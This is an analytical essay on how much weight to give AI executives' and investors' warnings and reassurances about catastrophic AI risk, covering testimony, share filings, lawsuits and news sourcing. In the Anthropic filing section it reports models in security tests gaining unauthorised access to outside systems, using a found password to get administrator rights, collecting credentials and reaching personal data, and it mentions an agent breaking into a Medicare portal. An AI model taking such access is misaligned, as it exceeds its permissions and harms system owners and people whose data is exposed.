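Altman testified before the Senate again on 8 May 2025, to lawmakers whom Fortune (2025) described as largely friendly and deferential. Senator Ted Cruz told the witnesses that SB 1047 had been "overwhelmingly defeated" and would have created a kind of vehicle-registration office for AI models. In fact, both houses had passed the bill by wide margins, and it did not require developers to get permission before releasing a model. Cruz then asked how harmful a European-style system of prior approval would be, and Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous" (Lima-Strong,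 2025).

A licence that a company needs before it can release a model is a form of prior approval, so Altman's position in 2025 contradicted his own earlier proposal. He had said in 2023 that licensing was meant for much stronger future systems, not the models of the day. That might have explained the difference, but he didn't mention it in 2025. In January 2025 he had also written that OpenAI now knew how to build artificial general intelligence, the kind of system he had wanted to license.

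His reasons in 2025 mostly concerned other policies. He said American companies needed computing power, algorithms and data, and he worried about restrictive rules on training data and whether the country could manufacture enough chips. None of this shows that testing a finished model before release would be disastrous. He told Senator Brian Schatz that self-regulation was not enough, but added that he had become more afraid of regulation going too far "as I've learned more about how the world works".

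DeepSeek's release of a strong model in January 2025 had made delay look more harmful. But evidence of danger had also grown. In February, OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats, which is close to one of the abilities that Altman had told Ossoff should trigger licensing. No country had yet tried licensing frontier models, so Altman could not have changed his mind after seeing it fail. OpenAI's commercial interests may also have influenced him.

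### The call for coordination

Altman's next change of position followed clearer evidence. He described the Hugging Face attack as the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and said on a podcast that developers might have to slow down to give society time to prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI also reported on its use of AI agents in its own research. Fortune (2026) noted that people still set the priorities, and that more than half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Those results are evidence of fast progress, but not of fully automated research.

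In September Altman told Oreskovic that the industry needed to put egos and competition aside (*OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*, 2026). Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that he backed safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards. These are close to his second and third proposals from 2023. Instead of an American licensing agency, he and Pachocki have proposed an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown when needed, according to The Decoder.

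The incidents of 2026 are good evidence that companies can lose control of their agents, and Altman saw that evidence from the inside. But the incidents don't show which institution would handle the problem best. For example, an agreement between competitors to slow down might break antitrust law, and whether it would is a question for lawyers. The April draft of SB 1047 had already addressed this difficulty by providing for confidential, state-organised meetings where developers could share safety practices without breaking that law.

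Companies can now also measure what they lose by being cautious. Landymore reported that Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. If Anthropic publishes what it lost through the delay and what its staff fixed in that time, legislators will have better evidence about the effects of slower development than Altman offered in either of his Senate appearances.

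## How financial interest changes what a statement is worth

Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei have all warned that AI could end in disaster, and all three lead companies that took steps towards selling shares to the public in 2026. Musk's SpaceX filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company must file before it first sells shares to American investors, on 20 May. OpenAI submitted one confidentially in June but had not decided on timing, according to Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*. Anthropic published its own on 26 October, about six weeks after Amodei's essay on slowing down. Jensen Huang also had a great deal at stake when he dismissed the warnings, because he was then chief executive of Nvidia. (NVIDIA announced his resignation on 12 November.)

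Technology executives and investors may be right about AI risk even when they profit from what they say. But people who profit from a belief may promote it whether or not it is true, so a listener learns less from hearing them do so.

### The argument that warnings are marketing

Michael Serazio, who chairs the communication department at Boston College, argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that warnings of doom can be "both alarmist and advertising". He says AI companies have spent vast sums on a business model that is still speculative, and investors will keep paying only if they believe the technology is extraordinarily powerful. Warnings that AI could kill everybody suggest that kind of power, and make it easier to believe that AI can also handle routine office work. Serazio doesn't accuse anyone of lying, and he allows that the danger may be real,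 but he thinks the warnings help to sell AI whether or not the speaker intends it.

Other critics think the warnings are aimed at legislators. An audit or safety test takes a much smaller share of a large company's revenue than of a start-up's. A company that is already ahead might therefore welcome strict rules and try to frighten legislators into passing them.

*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) argues that AI executives' talk of future catastrophes draws attention away from documented harms, such as discrimination and deepfakes. Kayser-Bril is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates automated decision-making. He contrasts the AI executives with American cigarette executives, who met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by calling for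 more research. European Commission documents from 2021 did not list the collapse of society among AI's risks. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the wording of the industry leaders' statement on extinction, and seconds later she praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed.

That speech shows that a politician can hold both ideas at once, but not that the first led to the second. Worry about large-scale harm has also produced some binding rules, since the European Union's 2024 AI Act puts extra duties on the makers of the most powerful general models. Kayser-Bril makes a stronger point when he notes that none of the executives who signed the March 2023 letter went on to pause, and Musk launched xAI four months later.

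Critics accuse AI companies of using fear to obtain strict rules and also of using it to avoid them. The two accusations can't both be true of every company, but different companies may want different things, and Altman has argued both for and against requiring approval before release. If critics treat every request as evidence of self-interest, however, no request could count as evidence against their view.

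### Who warned, and when

At the end of 2024, Musk was the only serving head of a large technology company who had explicitly said that AI threatened human existence, the journalist Garrison Lovely found in Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*. This counts against the idea that companies spread fear to sell AI, since nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms. Microsoft's Satya Nadella had said he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of general AI, Jeff Bezos of Amazon had called the idea of a murderous AI overlord overhyped, and Huang had compared AI to a microwave oven.

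A defender of the marketing argument could answer that these companies already had enormous revenues, while OpenAI and Anthropic had to persuade investors to pay for years of work on an unfinished technology and so had more reason to exaggerate its power.

Altman's and Amodei's history doesn't fit well with the idea that fear is good for raising money. If it were, they should have become gloomier over time. Altman was writing about the threat to humanity before OpenAI existed. In November 2023, when he had a famous product and needed billions of dollars, he said he didn't think "we're all going to go extinct". Amodei published a long essay on AI's benefits in October 2024, partly in response to his reputation as a pessimist. Lovely thinks investors, lawyers and regulators pushed both men to sound more cheerful as their companies grew.

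In the autumn of 2026, Altman and Musk warned more loudly than they had for years while their companies were preparing to sell shares, which complicates this account. That summer's break-ins gave them an honest reason to speak up, but someone trying to sell shares could have used the break-ins too. Altman's early fears were not entirely disinterested either, since he was running Y Combinator and about to help found OpenAI. Musk's first warnings are better evidence of sincerity, because in 2014 his companies made cars and rockets.

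Serazio has also studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes including efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. If companies believed that fear sold subscriptions, they would presumably have used it in their advertisements, though fear might still work on investors.

Jacob Coxon wrote in his resignation posts that the fear inside the companies was "not a marketing stunt". Anyone taking part in a stunt would write the same thing, so the denial is weak evidence on its own. His decision to leave two months early is much stronger evidence, because it meant giving up Anthropic shares.

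### What the people who reassure stand to gain

Huang told CBS in September that the warnings made no sense to him, "so they must be doing it for ulterior reasons", as Hong reported. He added that he didn't know what their motives were. Failing to make sense of a warning is poor evidence of an ulterior motive, because the listener may not have understood the reasons for it.

Huang's one specific suggestion was that the companies were asking for relief from existing laws. He may have been thinking of antitrust law, which a joint slowdown could violate. The day after his interview aired, the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported on a lawsuit accusing four AI developers of illegally agreeing to slow down, possibly harming paying subscribers. But companies would need the same relief whether they sincerely wanted to slow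 down together or wanted to form a cartel, so Huang could be right that they were asking for it but wrong about why.

Huang's own interest is easier to identify, since slower training would probably mean fewer orders for Nvidia's chips. In the two years after ChatGPT's release, Nvidia's market value rose from \$421 billion to \$3.4 trillion, according to Obsolete. But Nvidia can also profit a little from the fear that Huang complained about, because it agreed in November 2025 to invest up to \$10 billion in Anthropic and it offers software for controlling AI agents. A chief executive who leaves the job but keeps the shares still has a financial interest.

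The evidence about Mark Zuckerberg's motives is more direct. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, which Lovely cites, Zuckerberg asked Musk to tone down his warnings when they first met in 2014. Metz writes that Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think companies like Facebook would harm the world with AI. This is a second-hand account of one meeting, but no comparable account describes an executive planning to frighten people for profit.

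Investors who oppose regulation often own stakes in the companies it would affect. Andreessen Horowitz, which fought California's SB 1047, had led a funding round for the French developer Mistral in December 2023 and joined one for xAI in May 2024. Musk, who founded xAI and owned far more of it, endorsed the bill. His support was not purely against his own interests, since the bill would also have constrained OpenAI, which he was suing. Still, two investors in the same company took opposite sides, so knowing what someone owns is not enough to predict what they will say.

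In November 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex." *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) traces the claim to research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who found that a few donors, including the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, had put more than \$1 billion into work on existential risk. Sacks argued that the money had changed minds, citing a poll in which 83 percent of people in China but only 39 percent in the United States thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in too many other ways for that comparison to show much. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about the donors' movement, replied that most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs, not the fears those donors talk about. He also said that a risk is no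 less serious because some rich people believe in it. By the same reasoning, Sacks's investments don't show that he is wrong.

### What a statement adds to belief

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the risk from AI is high. Out of 1,000 possible worlds, 100 would then be high-risk and 900 low-risk. If executives warn 60 percent of the time when the risk is high and 50 percent of the time when it is low, they warn in 60 of the high-risk worlds and 450 of the low-risk ones. Only 60 of those 510 warnings come from high-risk worlds, so hearing one should raise the listener's estimate from 10 percent to about 12 percent.

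If executives still warned with probability 0.6 when the risk is high but only 0.1 when it is low, they would give 60 justified warnings and 90 unjustified ones, and a warning would raise the listener's belief that the risk is high to 40 percent. The warning would be worth more because executives would be less likely than before to give it when the risk is low, even though they would be no more likely to give it when the risk is high.

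A denial works the same way. Suppose a chip seller denies the danger 95 percent of the time when the risk is low and 80 percent of the time when it is high, and otherwise warns. His denial lowers a listener's belief that the risk is high only from 10 percent to about 9 percent, because he would probably have denied the danger anyway. A warning from him would raise it to 31 percent.

| What the listener hears | Probability of hearing it if the risk is high | Probability if the risk is low | Belief afterwards (from 10%) |
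|---|---|---|---|
| Warning from someone who often warns regardless | 0.6 | 0.5 | 12% |
| Warning from someone who seldom warns without cause | 0.6 | 0.1 | 40% |
| Denial from the chip seller | 0.8 | 0.95 | 9% |
| Warning from the chip seller | 0.2 | 0.05 | 31% |
| Denial from someone who seldom denies a real danger | 0.1 | 0.6 | 2% |

Nobody has measured these probabilities for real executives, and much of the argument about motives is a disagreement about how large they are. A reader convinced by Serazio will put Amodei in the first row, while one convinced by Lovely will move him towards the second.

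Goldman's caution about agreement applies here too. Five independent warnings of the weakest kind would raise belief from 10 percent to about 22 percent, but warnings from five executives responding to the same market would raise it little more than a single warning would.

A sincere warning is not necessarily an accurate one. The first row could describe a cynic who warns for financial gain, or an honest executive who is bad at judging the danger and becomes alarmed 60 percent of the time when the risk is high and 50 percent when it is low. The listener should move to 12 percent in both cases. Proof that Amodei is sincere would rule out the cynic, but it would not show that he can tell a dangerous future from a safe one.

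### Statements that cost the speaker something

Courts normally exclude second-hand statements because they can't question the person who made them. They make an exception for a statement against interest, which is one so damaging to the speaker's money or legal position that a reasonable person would not have made it without believing it. California's version also requires the speaker to have had "sufficient knowledge of the subject", evidently because someone can sincerely say something against their own interest and still be mistaken.

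AI companies' warnings that their products might kill their customers are unusual for a business, but they are statements against interest only if they hurt the company. Anthropic's warnings seem to have hurt it only modestly. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company has raised \$141 billion. The State of AI, a website that covers the industry, called existential risk "an unusually cheap thing" for Anthropic to have discussed for five years.

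A company's actions can cost it more money than its statements do. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using them. This is good evidence that the company is willing to lose business over some of its principles, though those principles concern how customers use AI rather than whether AI escapes control.

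Amodei's proposal to slow the whole industry would hurt Anthropic less than slowing down alone, because its rivals would have to wait too. Mowshowitz concluded from the share-offering document that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators but would not otherwise slow down on its own. But a month later, Anthropic announced a training delay without a matching promise from competitors. Because the company can't recover even a few weeks of lost time, the delay is better evidence of concern than another essay would have been.

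Huang's remark about shutting down labs that can't control their products would be costly to Nvidia if he expected there to be such labs. He plainly doesn't, so he gave up very little by making the remark. He would risk more by naming a test result that would change his mind and then urging Nvidia to stop supplying any developer whose model produced it.

### What Anthropic told investors

American securities law gives executives a reason to choose their words more carefully in share-offering documents than on stage. A company selling shares must describe the important risks of buying them, and investors can sue over a false statement or a serious omission.

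*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that people within the company shared this concern. Anthropic said that its models increasingly do its research, including safety research, and that misaligned behaviour could undermine that work. It also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident, a warning about the size of the possible damage rather than the likelihood of the incident.

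These admissions would carry more weight if Anthropic had been free to leave them out. Investors can sue a company for hiding a danger but have little to complain about if it lists one that never materialises, so lawyers tend to list everything. Anthropic's risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). But that length is weak evidence of catastrophic risk, because the quantum-computing company Quantinuum used 50,400 words and few people think quantum computers will cause human extinction.

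Readers can learn more from the facts in the document. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests, one more than it had reported in July. One of them used a password it found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed settings and reached an individual's personal information. Anthropic also said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. Investigators could check all of this, and a false account could be expensive, whereas nobody could disprove the claim "could pose existential risks".

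Mills called the document unusually candid. Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger to sound like a normal company. Both can be right, since Mills was comparing the document with other companies' filings and Mowshowitz was comparing it with what Anthropic's leaders say elsewhere. If Mowshowitz is right, the document is also evidence against the idea that fear attracts capital, because Anthropic played down the danger while using the document to sell shares. Its lawyers' caution may explain some of that.

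The law is also designed to protect shareholders, not everyone else. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) mainly complains that Anthropic said little about the risks to the rest of the public, and he calls for a second prospectus for them. Readers would learn more about catastrophic risks from an honest second prospectus than from the first, provided that someone could penalise the company for getting it wrong.

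### Leaders' warnings in court

On 12 November 2026, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The four nonprofits want to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private parties sue only if they have lost money or property. The groups therefore say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threatened harms, according to Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

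Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens mostly with the companies' own warnings. It quotes Amodei's 25 percent estimate, Musk's talk of "civilization destruction" and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". In 2016 Zuckerberg called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, but the complaint also includes his later remark about making sure that humanity keeps control of superintelligence. By the reasoning about the chip seller, this mild concession from an earlier skeptic may be worth more than another warning from Musk.

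The quotations vary in quality as evidence. Altman said in 2015 that AI will probably lead to the end of the world, but he followed this with a quip about the great companies people would build in the meantime, and in 2023 he said nearly the opposite. Amodei's 25 percent covers bad outcomes in general, while the plaintiffs write of odds that include everyone's death. Such statements can help show what the leaders believed and when, which matters in a case about whether they acted responsibly. To show that the danger is real, the plaintiffs also need the independent experts they mention and the record of what AI agents have already done.

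Plaintiffs can generally use a company's own statements against it in court, whether or not making them carried any risk at the time. When Altman joked about the end of the world, he had no reason to expect a lawsuit, but executives do now. One group of plaintiffs accuses their companies of agreeing to slow down, and another accuses them of failing to stop. The safest response to both suits would be for executives to say less. If they do, the public will hear fewer warnings but should take the remaining ones more seriously.

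On 30 November, eighteen days after the nonprofits sued, Altman and Amodei both called again for limits on AI. Both knew that opposing lawyers would read their statements, which makes it somewhat less likely that the statements were purely a sales pitch. But a defendant might also want a judge to see that he had asked for limits, so the statements were not clearly against either man's interest.

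## How the press and executives' own channels amplify them

In February 2025 Elon Musk told Joe Rogan, a comedian who hosts one of the world's most popular podcasts, that there was a 20 percent chance AI would annihilate humanity. News sites put the figure in their headlines. An interviewer later asked Jensen Huang about it, and TechSpot published a story about his answer. At no point did Musk have to explain how he had arrived at 20 percent, and no one had to consult a person who studies the question.

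### From a remark to a headline

Rogan could have asked where the number came from, but few podcast hosts know enough about AI to test the answer. The reporter who writes the first story has the next chance to check it, traditionally by calling someone without a stake in the matter. That call is the slowest step, because a reporter can quote a podcast at any hour but a professor may not call back until the next day. An editor then writes a headline, which has little room for doubts. When another executive reacts, the story gains a second side, but Huang fills the space an independent expert might have had and is no better placed than Musk to estimate the chance of extinction.

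In *"CEO Said A Thing!" Journalism*, Karl Bode, who used to cover telecoms companies, mocks stories that report an executive's claim and nothing else. Under his sarcastic rules for writing one, the reporter must never challenge the claim, mention the executive's past failures, quote an independent expert or check later whether the claim came true.

In one headline Bode collected, TechRadar reported that Altman had predicted "Artificial Superintelligence (AGI)" within the year. Researchers usually use AGI, or artificial general intelligence, for a system that matches people at most mental work, and superintelligence for one far beyond them. An expert could have quickly corrected the headline. Bode also complains that many outlets repeated Musk's offer to help pay American airport security staff without mentioning his earlier claims, such as that he would cut \$2 trillion from government spending.

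Bode thinks the press does this to serve the rich. Journalists interviewed for the Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* attributed it to deadlines and traffic targets. Some said they regularly wrote stories from press releases, though others strongly denied it. A tabloid technology reporter admitted to reusing quotes gathered by other journalists, and called this "bridging the line with stealing". Stories that reuse quotes this way probably won't include an independent expert if the original story didn't.

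Bode chose his own examples, so they can't show how common such stories are. But the three outlets he names as the worst offenders, Business Insider, Fortune and Forbes, supplied about a quarter of the American articles (1,952 of 7,983) in the collection behind *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), more than any other American sites.

### Counting the sources

Sourcing studies, which count the people who appear in a sample of news stories, give a less selective picture. The best known is a British factsheet, *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen and Nielsen, 2018). In the United States, *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) examined three newspapers over a year shortly before ChatGPT's release, and *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) examined one of the three in early 2024. *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian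 News* (Hernandes and Corsi, 2024) used software to find names in the articles it sampled.

The newest counts come from CARMA, a company that monitors the media for corporate clients. *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* (CARMA, 2026) and *Media optimism anchors global AI narrative despite gap in public trust* (Marketing-Interactive, 2026) give CARMA's results for 2025. *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026) gives its results for the first half of 2026.

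| Count | Sample | Period | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brennen and Nielsen | Six British outlets | Eight months, published 2018 | Individual sources | 33% from industry, 17% academics |
| Vicsek and colleagues | 208 articles in the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal* | July 2021–June 2022 | Articles citing each kind of source | 75% cited company people, 64% cited researchers or programmers outside companies |
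| Hernandes and Corsi | 3,560 articles in 13 Brazilian outlets | July 2023–February 2024 | Mentions of names | Altman 1,070, Musk 798 |
| Barakat | *New York Times* articles on AI | January–March 2024 | People quoted | 67% worked in commercial technology |
| CARMA | 12,000 articles in 500 outlets | 2025 | Leading groups of commentators | Chief executives 43%, academics 26%, regulators 20% |
| Sanchis | 6,006 articles in 500 outlets | January–June 2026 | Leading groups of commentators | Chief executives 30%, other senior executives 25%, regulators 22%, academics 14% |

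These figures can't show a trend, because the researchers counted different things. Accounts of even the British figure differ. The Reuters Institute's press release, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, reports that a third of *articles* were based on industry sources, mostly chief executives or other senior managers. The institute's later work on academics and Nielsen's overview, *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, instead give a third as the proportion of *sources* that came from industry, which is probably right. The press release adds that 12 percent of the articles mentioned Musk.

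Barakat's *Selective Perspectives* found that 67 percent of quotations came from "commercial technology", a category that includes engineers and researchers as well as executives, so the executives' share must have been lower. The remaining third covered everyone else, including government and universities, and only 6 percent of those quoted came from civil society organisations. Barakat also noticed that some articles called people from the industry "AI experts", while another called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert".

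In Canada, *Entraîner l'actualité*, by Dandurand, Blottière and colleagues, examined AI coverage from 2012 to 2021. According to Nielsen, it found that the established media treated AI more as business news than as science, and that few critical voices appeared.

Chief executives' share fell from 43 to 30 percent between CARMA's two counts, but the figures may not be comparable because the 2026 chart has a separate category for other senior executives. Together, the two categories come to 55 percent. Sanchis writes in her summary that chief executives made up almost half of all commentators, which doesn't match her chart. The counts are more useful for comparing individual leaders. Among the industry leaders CARMA tracked, Amodei's share of coverage rose from 4 to 17 percent after Anthropic clashed with the US government, placing him third behind Musk, at 30 percent, and Altman, at 28.

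All six counts cover news about AI in general, and much of that news has nothing to do with catastrophe. Nearly 60 percent of the British articles concerned industry products (including running shoes), announcements and initiatives. Only a few of the 208 American articles mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) criticizes earlier studies of the news for not engaging with AI's risks. That study and *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* both isolated coverage of risks, but they compared the risks across countries and political leanings and did not compare speakers. In a thesis at the London School of Economics, Andrea Horvathova closely read selected British articles to find the main proponents of existential risk and the people the coverage left out. Her method can identify voices but can't establish their share. Nobody seems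 to have published the most relevant figure, the proportion of executives among the people journalists quote on whether AI could kill everyone.

### Whether the share is too large

Executives appear in the news partly because they and their companies do newsworthy things. On the busiest day in the Brazilian sample, 13 July 2023, 19 of the 53 articles were about Google launching its chatbot in Brazil. Another 143 articles in the sample dealt with OpenAI's board dismissing Altman and then taking him back, which reporters could not cover without naming him. The three months Barakat studied included 29 February 2024, when Musk sued Altman and OpenAI. Reporters also sometimes quote executives to hold them to account. When OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal, journalists had to include the company to inform readers properly.

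The industry's share of quotes in AI coverage could come partly from what the stories are about. Suppose, hypothetically, that 60 percent of AI stories are about something a company did, and each quotes two company people and one outsider. The other 40 percent each quote one company person and two outsiders. Company people would then make up 53 percent of everyone quoted, even though every story included an outsider and reporters chose sources to fit the story.

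The Reuters Institute's study of academics is better evidence of undue weight, because it compares people in the same occupation. The researchers counted mentions in 114 news outlets, up to September 2019, of the 150 most cited AI academics in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States. The 16 percent with ties to industry received 65 percent of the mentions but only 18 percent of the academic citations. In the researchers' model, scholars with industry ties received on average about 35 times as many mentions as those without in Britain and 21 times as many in the United States, though both estimates were very uncertain.

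The model showed no relation between how often other academics cited a scholar and how often the press did. This counts against the idea that reporters choose sources for their standing in the field, although everyone in the sample was already near the top of it, which makes a relation harder to detect. The researchers also warned that cause and effect may run the other way, with companies hiring scholars who were already famous. Researchers at DeepMind had also done work that deserved attention, since the company's program beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016.

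Vicsek and colleagues came closest to measuring what Bode describes. Three graduate students coded each article on 40 variables, including whether the people it cited had a stake in the AI product under discussion. Of the 208 articles, 52 cited only people with a stake. Of these, 71 percent emphasised the product's benefits, compared with 46 percent of the articles that also cited other people and 12 percent of those that cited no one with a stake. Eleven of the 52 still emphasised the product's drawbacks because the journalists added their own criticisms. The other 41, about a fifth of the sample, might fit Bode's description.

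A fifth is a large share, but far from the universal habit he portrays. The three newspapers have more time and specialist staff than most, and none is on his list of the worst offenders, so the share is probably higher elsewhere. The sources may not have caused the difference in tone, since a story about a successful launch would sound cheerful whoever was quoted. Quoting someone outside a company also doesn't ensure a disinterested view. Vicsek and her colleagues noticed that university researchers often described systems they were developing themselves, and could be as invested in them as someone selling a product.

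Coverage that relies heavily on the industry isn't necessarily optimistic. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) used language models to extract the lesson from each of 8,924 articles about AI, published in four regions between 2022 and 2024. North American articles were about 15 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary lesson than those from the other regions. Controlling for tone removed two-thirds of that gap, and North American articles on other subjects were also gloomier. Nielsen mentions that many computer scientists complain privately about a press obsessed with "killer robots", even though most research finds AI coverage positive overall.

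Both complaints could be fair, because executives supply alarming quotations as well as cheerful ones. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a different problem, which João Magalhães and Rik Smit found in three newspapers from the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil. Between 2020 and 2023, the newspapers treated AI's arrival as inevitable, though they did not simply promote it and often compared it to nuclear weapons. Magalhães thinks this served the companies. Musk, in his warnings, and Huang, in his reassurances, have mostly assumed that somebody will build much stronger systems, and reporters who go back and forth between the two men may seldom quote people who question that assumption.

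### Channels of their own

Musk can also reach the public without reporters. He bought Twitter in October 2022, renamed it X, and has more than 200 million followers there. In February 2023, his post about the Super Bowl drew about 9 million views, while President Biden's drew 29 million. Engineers then changed the ranking system to multiply the scores of Musk's posts by 1,000, according to the technology newsletter Platformer.

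Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic, two Australian media scholars, later compared Musk's account with other prominent ones before and after mid-July 2024. Views of his posts rose by 138 percent and reposts by 238 percent, well above the changes for the other accounts. The researchers could measure engagement but could not inspect the ranking system. Musk had endorsed Donald Trump on the day the increase began, minutes after a gunman shot at Trump, so interest in his account would have risen even without a change to the ranking system.

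In 2023, Germain Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned American users of X to its ranked feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. They reported in *Nature* in 2026 that the ranked feed showed people more conservative material and fewer posts from traditional news organisations. The study was about politics, but if the same holds for AI, an executive's post on X has an advantage over a newspaper article that checks its claims.

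Podcasts let executives speak for hours rather than seconds. In his first conversation with Rogan, in September 2018, Musk said he had tried for years to persuade people to slow down AI and had given up. The episode has had more than 60 million views on YouTube, though most people remember it because he smoked marijuana. Spotify reported in 2024 that Rogan's show had 14.5 million followers on its platform. Sanchis found that AI was an increasingly popular topic on the world's top 100 podcasts, and described them as a "playground for CEOs" with good news to deliver.

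The investors David Sacks, Chamath Palihapitiya, Jason Calacanis and David Friedberg own and host *All-In*, a podcast with roughly a million YouTube subscribers. They argue with one another and with their guests, but they share a profession. When Travis Kalanick described his "vibe physics" on the show, none of them was a physicist who could have said whether he was near a breakthrough.

Andreessen Horowitz publishes its partners' essays and podcasts, and newspapers then report on them, as they did with *Why AI Will Save the World*. In April 2026 OpenAI bought TBPN, a daily talk show about the technology business, and promised its hosts editorial independence. The show had about 70,000 viewers an episode, far fewer than Joe Rogan's podcast, but many of them worked in the technology industry or invested in it.

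These channels also have an advantage over the press. Amodei set out his reasons at length in his essay on pacing the frontier, so readers could find the weak step in his forecast about the internet, which they could not have done from a headline. A three-hour interview may also reveal that a speaker has no reasons to give. But listeners have to notice this themselves, because usually nobody present knows enough to object or can do so without consequences.

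### Why Coxon's post travelled

Jacob Coxon had no fortune or podcast and held no office when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. Two days later, his post saying that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone had 24.1 million views, according to Zeteo. The evening after his resignation, he told Anderson Cooper on CNN that he feared AI improving itself more than what current models could do.

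X counts a view each time a post appears on a signed-in user's screen, so it may count the same person more than once. The 24 million views came from fewer than 24 million people, and many of them will have scrolled past. The same caution applies to the much larger totals newspapers reported for the whole thread. Even so, the audience's size seems to contradict the idea that the public hears mainly from the rich and powerful.

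Evan Hubinger's reply was seen even more widely. He quoted the post 83 minutes after it appeared and wrote that Coxon was correct, and his own post reached 40.2 million views. That is odd, because fewer people had liked or reposted it:

| | Views | Likes | Reposts | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | 24.1 million | 119,000 | 13,800 | 1,320 |
| Hubinger | 40.2 million | 57,100 | 9,280 | 4,660 |

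Hubinger's post led only in views and replies, and X's ranking system might explain why. The code that X published in 2023 gave an expected reply 27 times as much weight as an expected like, because replies keep people on the site. Under that weighting, a post that makes thousands of people want to argue would reach more people than one they quietly approve of. X has since rebuilt the system, so this may not be the explanation. X also belongs to Musk's SpaceX, which competes with both companies that Coxon accused. No evidence has emerged that anyone there promoted the thread, though X's owner had no obvious commercial reason to suppress it.

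The timing also helped. Readers had spent the summer learning about AI agents that broke into other people's computers, so a warning from inside the laboratories helped them understand those events. Coxon also wrote a simple, frightening sentence with a deadline. But other people had been writing frightening sentences about AI for years. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has never worked for a frontier developer, has argued since the 2000s that advanced AI would probably kill everyone. An outsider can reach a large audience, as he and Nate Soares did with their 2025 bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but it took Yudkowsky about twenty years.

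Coxon named both of his former employers in his first post, and the replies that spread his warning came largely from people who said they worked for an AI company. Anna Wang's reply drew 2 million views. The press was already citing former employees, who have the authority of having worked at a laboratory and are freer to criticise it after leaving. In the American newspapers that Vicsek and her colleagues studied, 32 articles cited a former company employee and only 8 cited an activist. The articles that cited former employees were mostly critical of AI.

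Affiliation can't be the whole explanation. Jan Leike had led safety research at OpenAI when he resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had come second to "shiny products". He was far more senior than Coxon, and newspapers covered his departure, but his posts reached far fewer people. Coxon spoke after the summer's incidents, and within hours several colleagues who still worked for the company he had just left publicly confirmed what he said. This in effect spared reporters the work of finding someone qualified to comment, although the colleagues' jobs meant that they were not independent experts.

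Measuring how much the company names contributed would require a stranger to have posted the same words on the same day. The comparison with the 300 academics suggests that the names contributed a great deal, and that reporters and readers respond to closeness to the companies as well as to wealth or rank. In Coxon's case, some of that response was justified, because an outsider could only have guessed at the beliefs he described. But the headlines tended to conflate whether people held those beliefs with whether the beliefs were true. Zeteo ran a headline about nine "AI experts" warning that AI could kill everyone "very soon", although Hubinger had spoken of a decade and Jason Wolfe had given no figure.

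## How executives and investors reach lawmakers and presidents

Executives and investors also speak directly to the officials who set AI policy. The ways they reach these officials differ in who chooses the speakers and who can contradict them.

| Route | Who chooses the speakers | Who can contradict them |
|---|---|---|
| Testimony to Congress | The committee's majority, which usually leaves some places to the minority | Lawmakers and other witnesses, on the public record |
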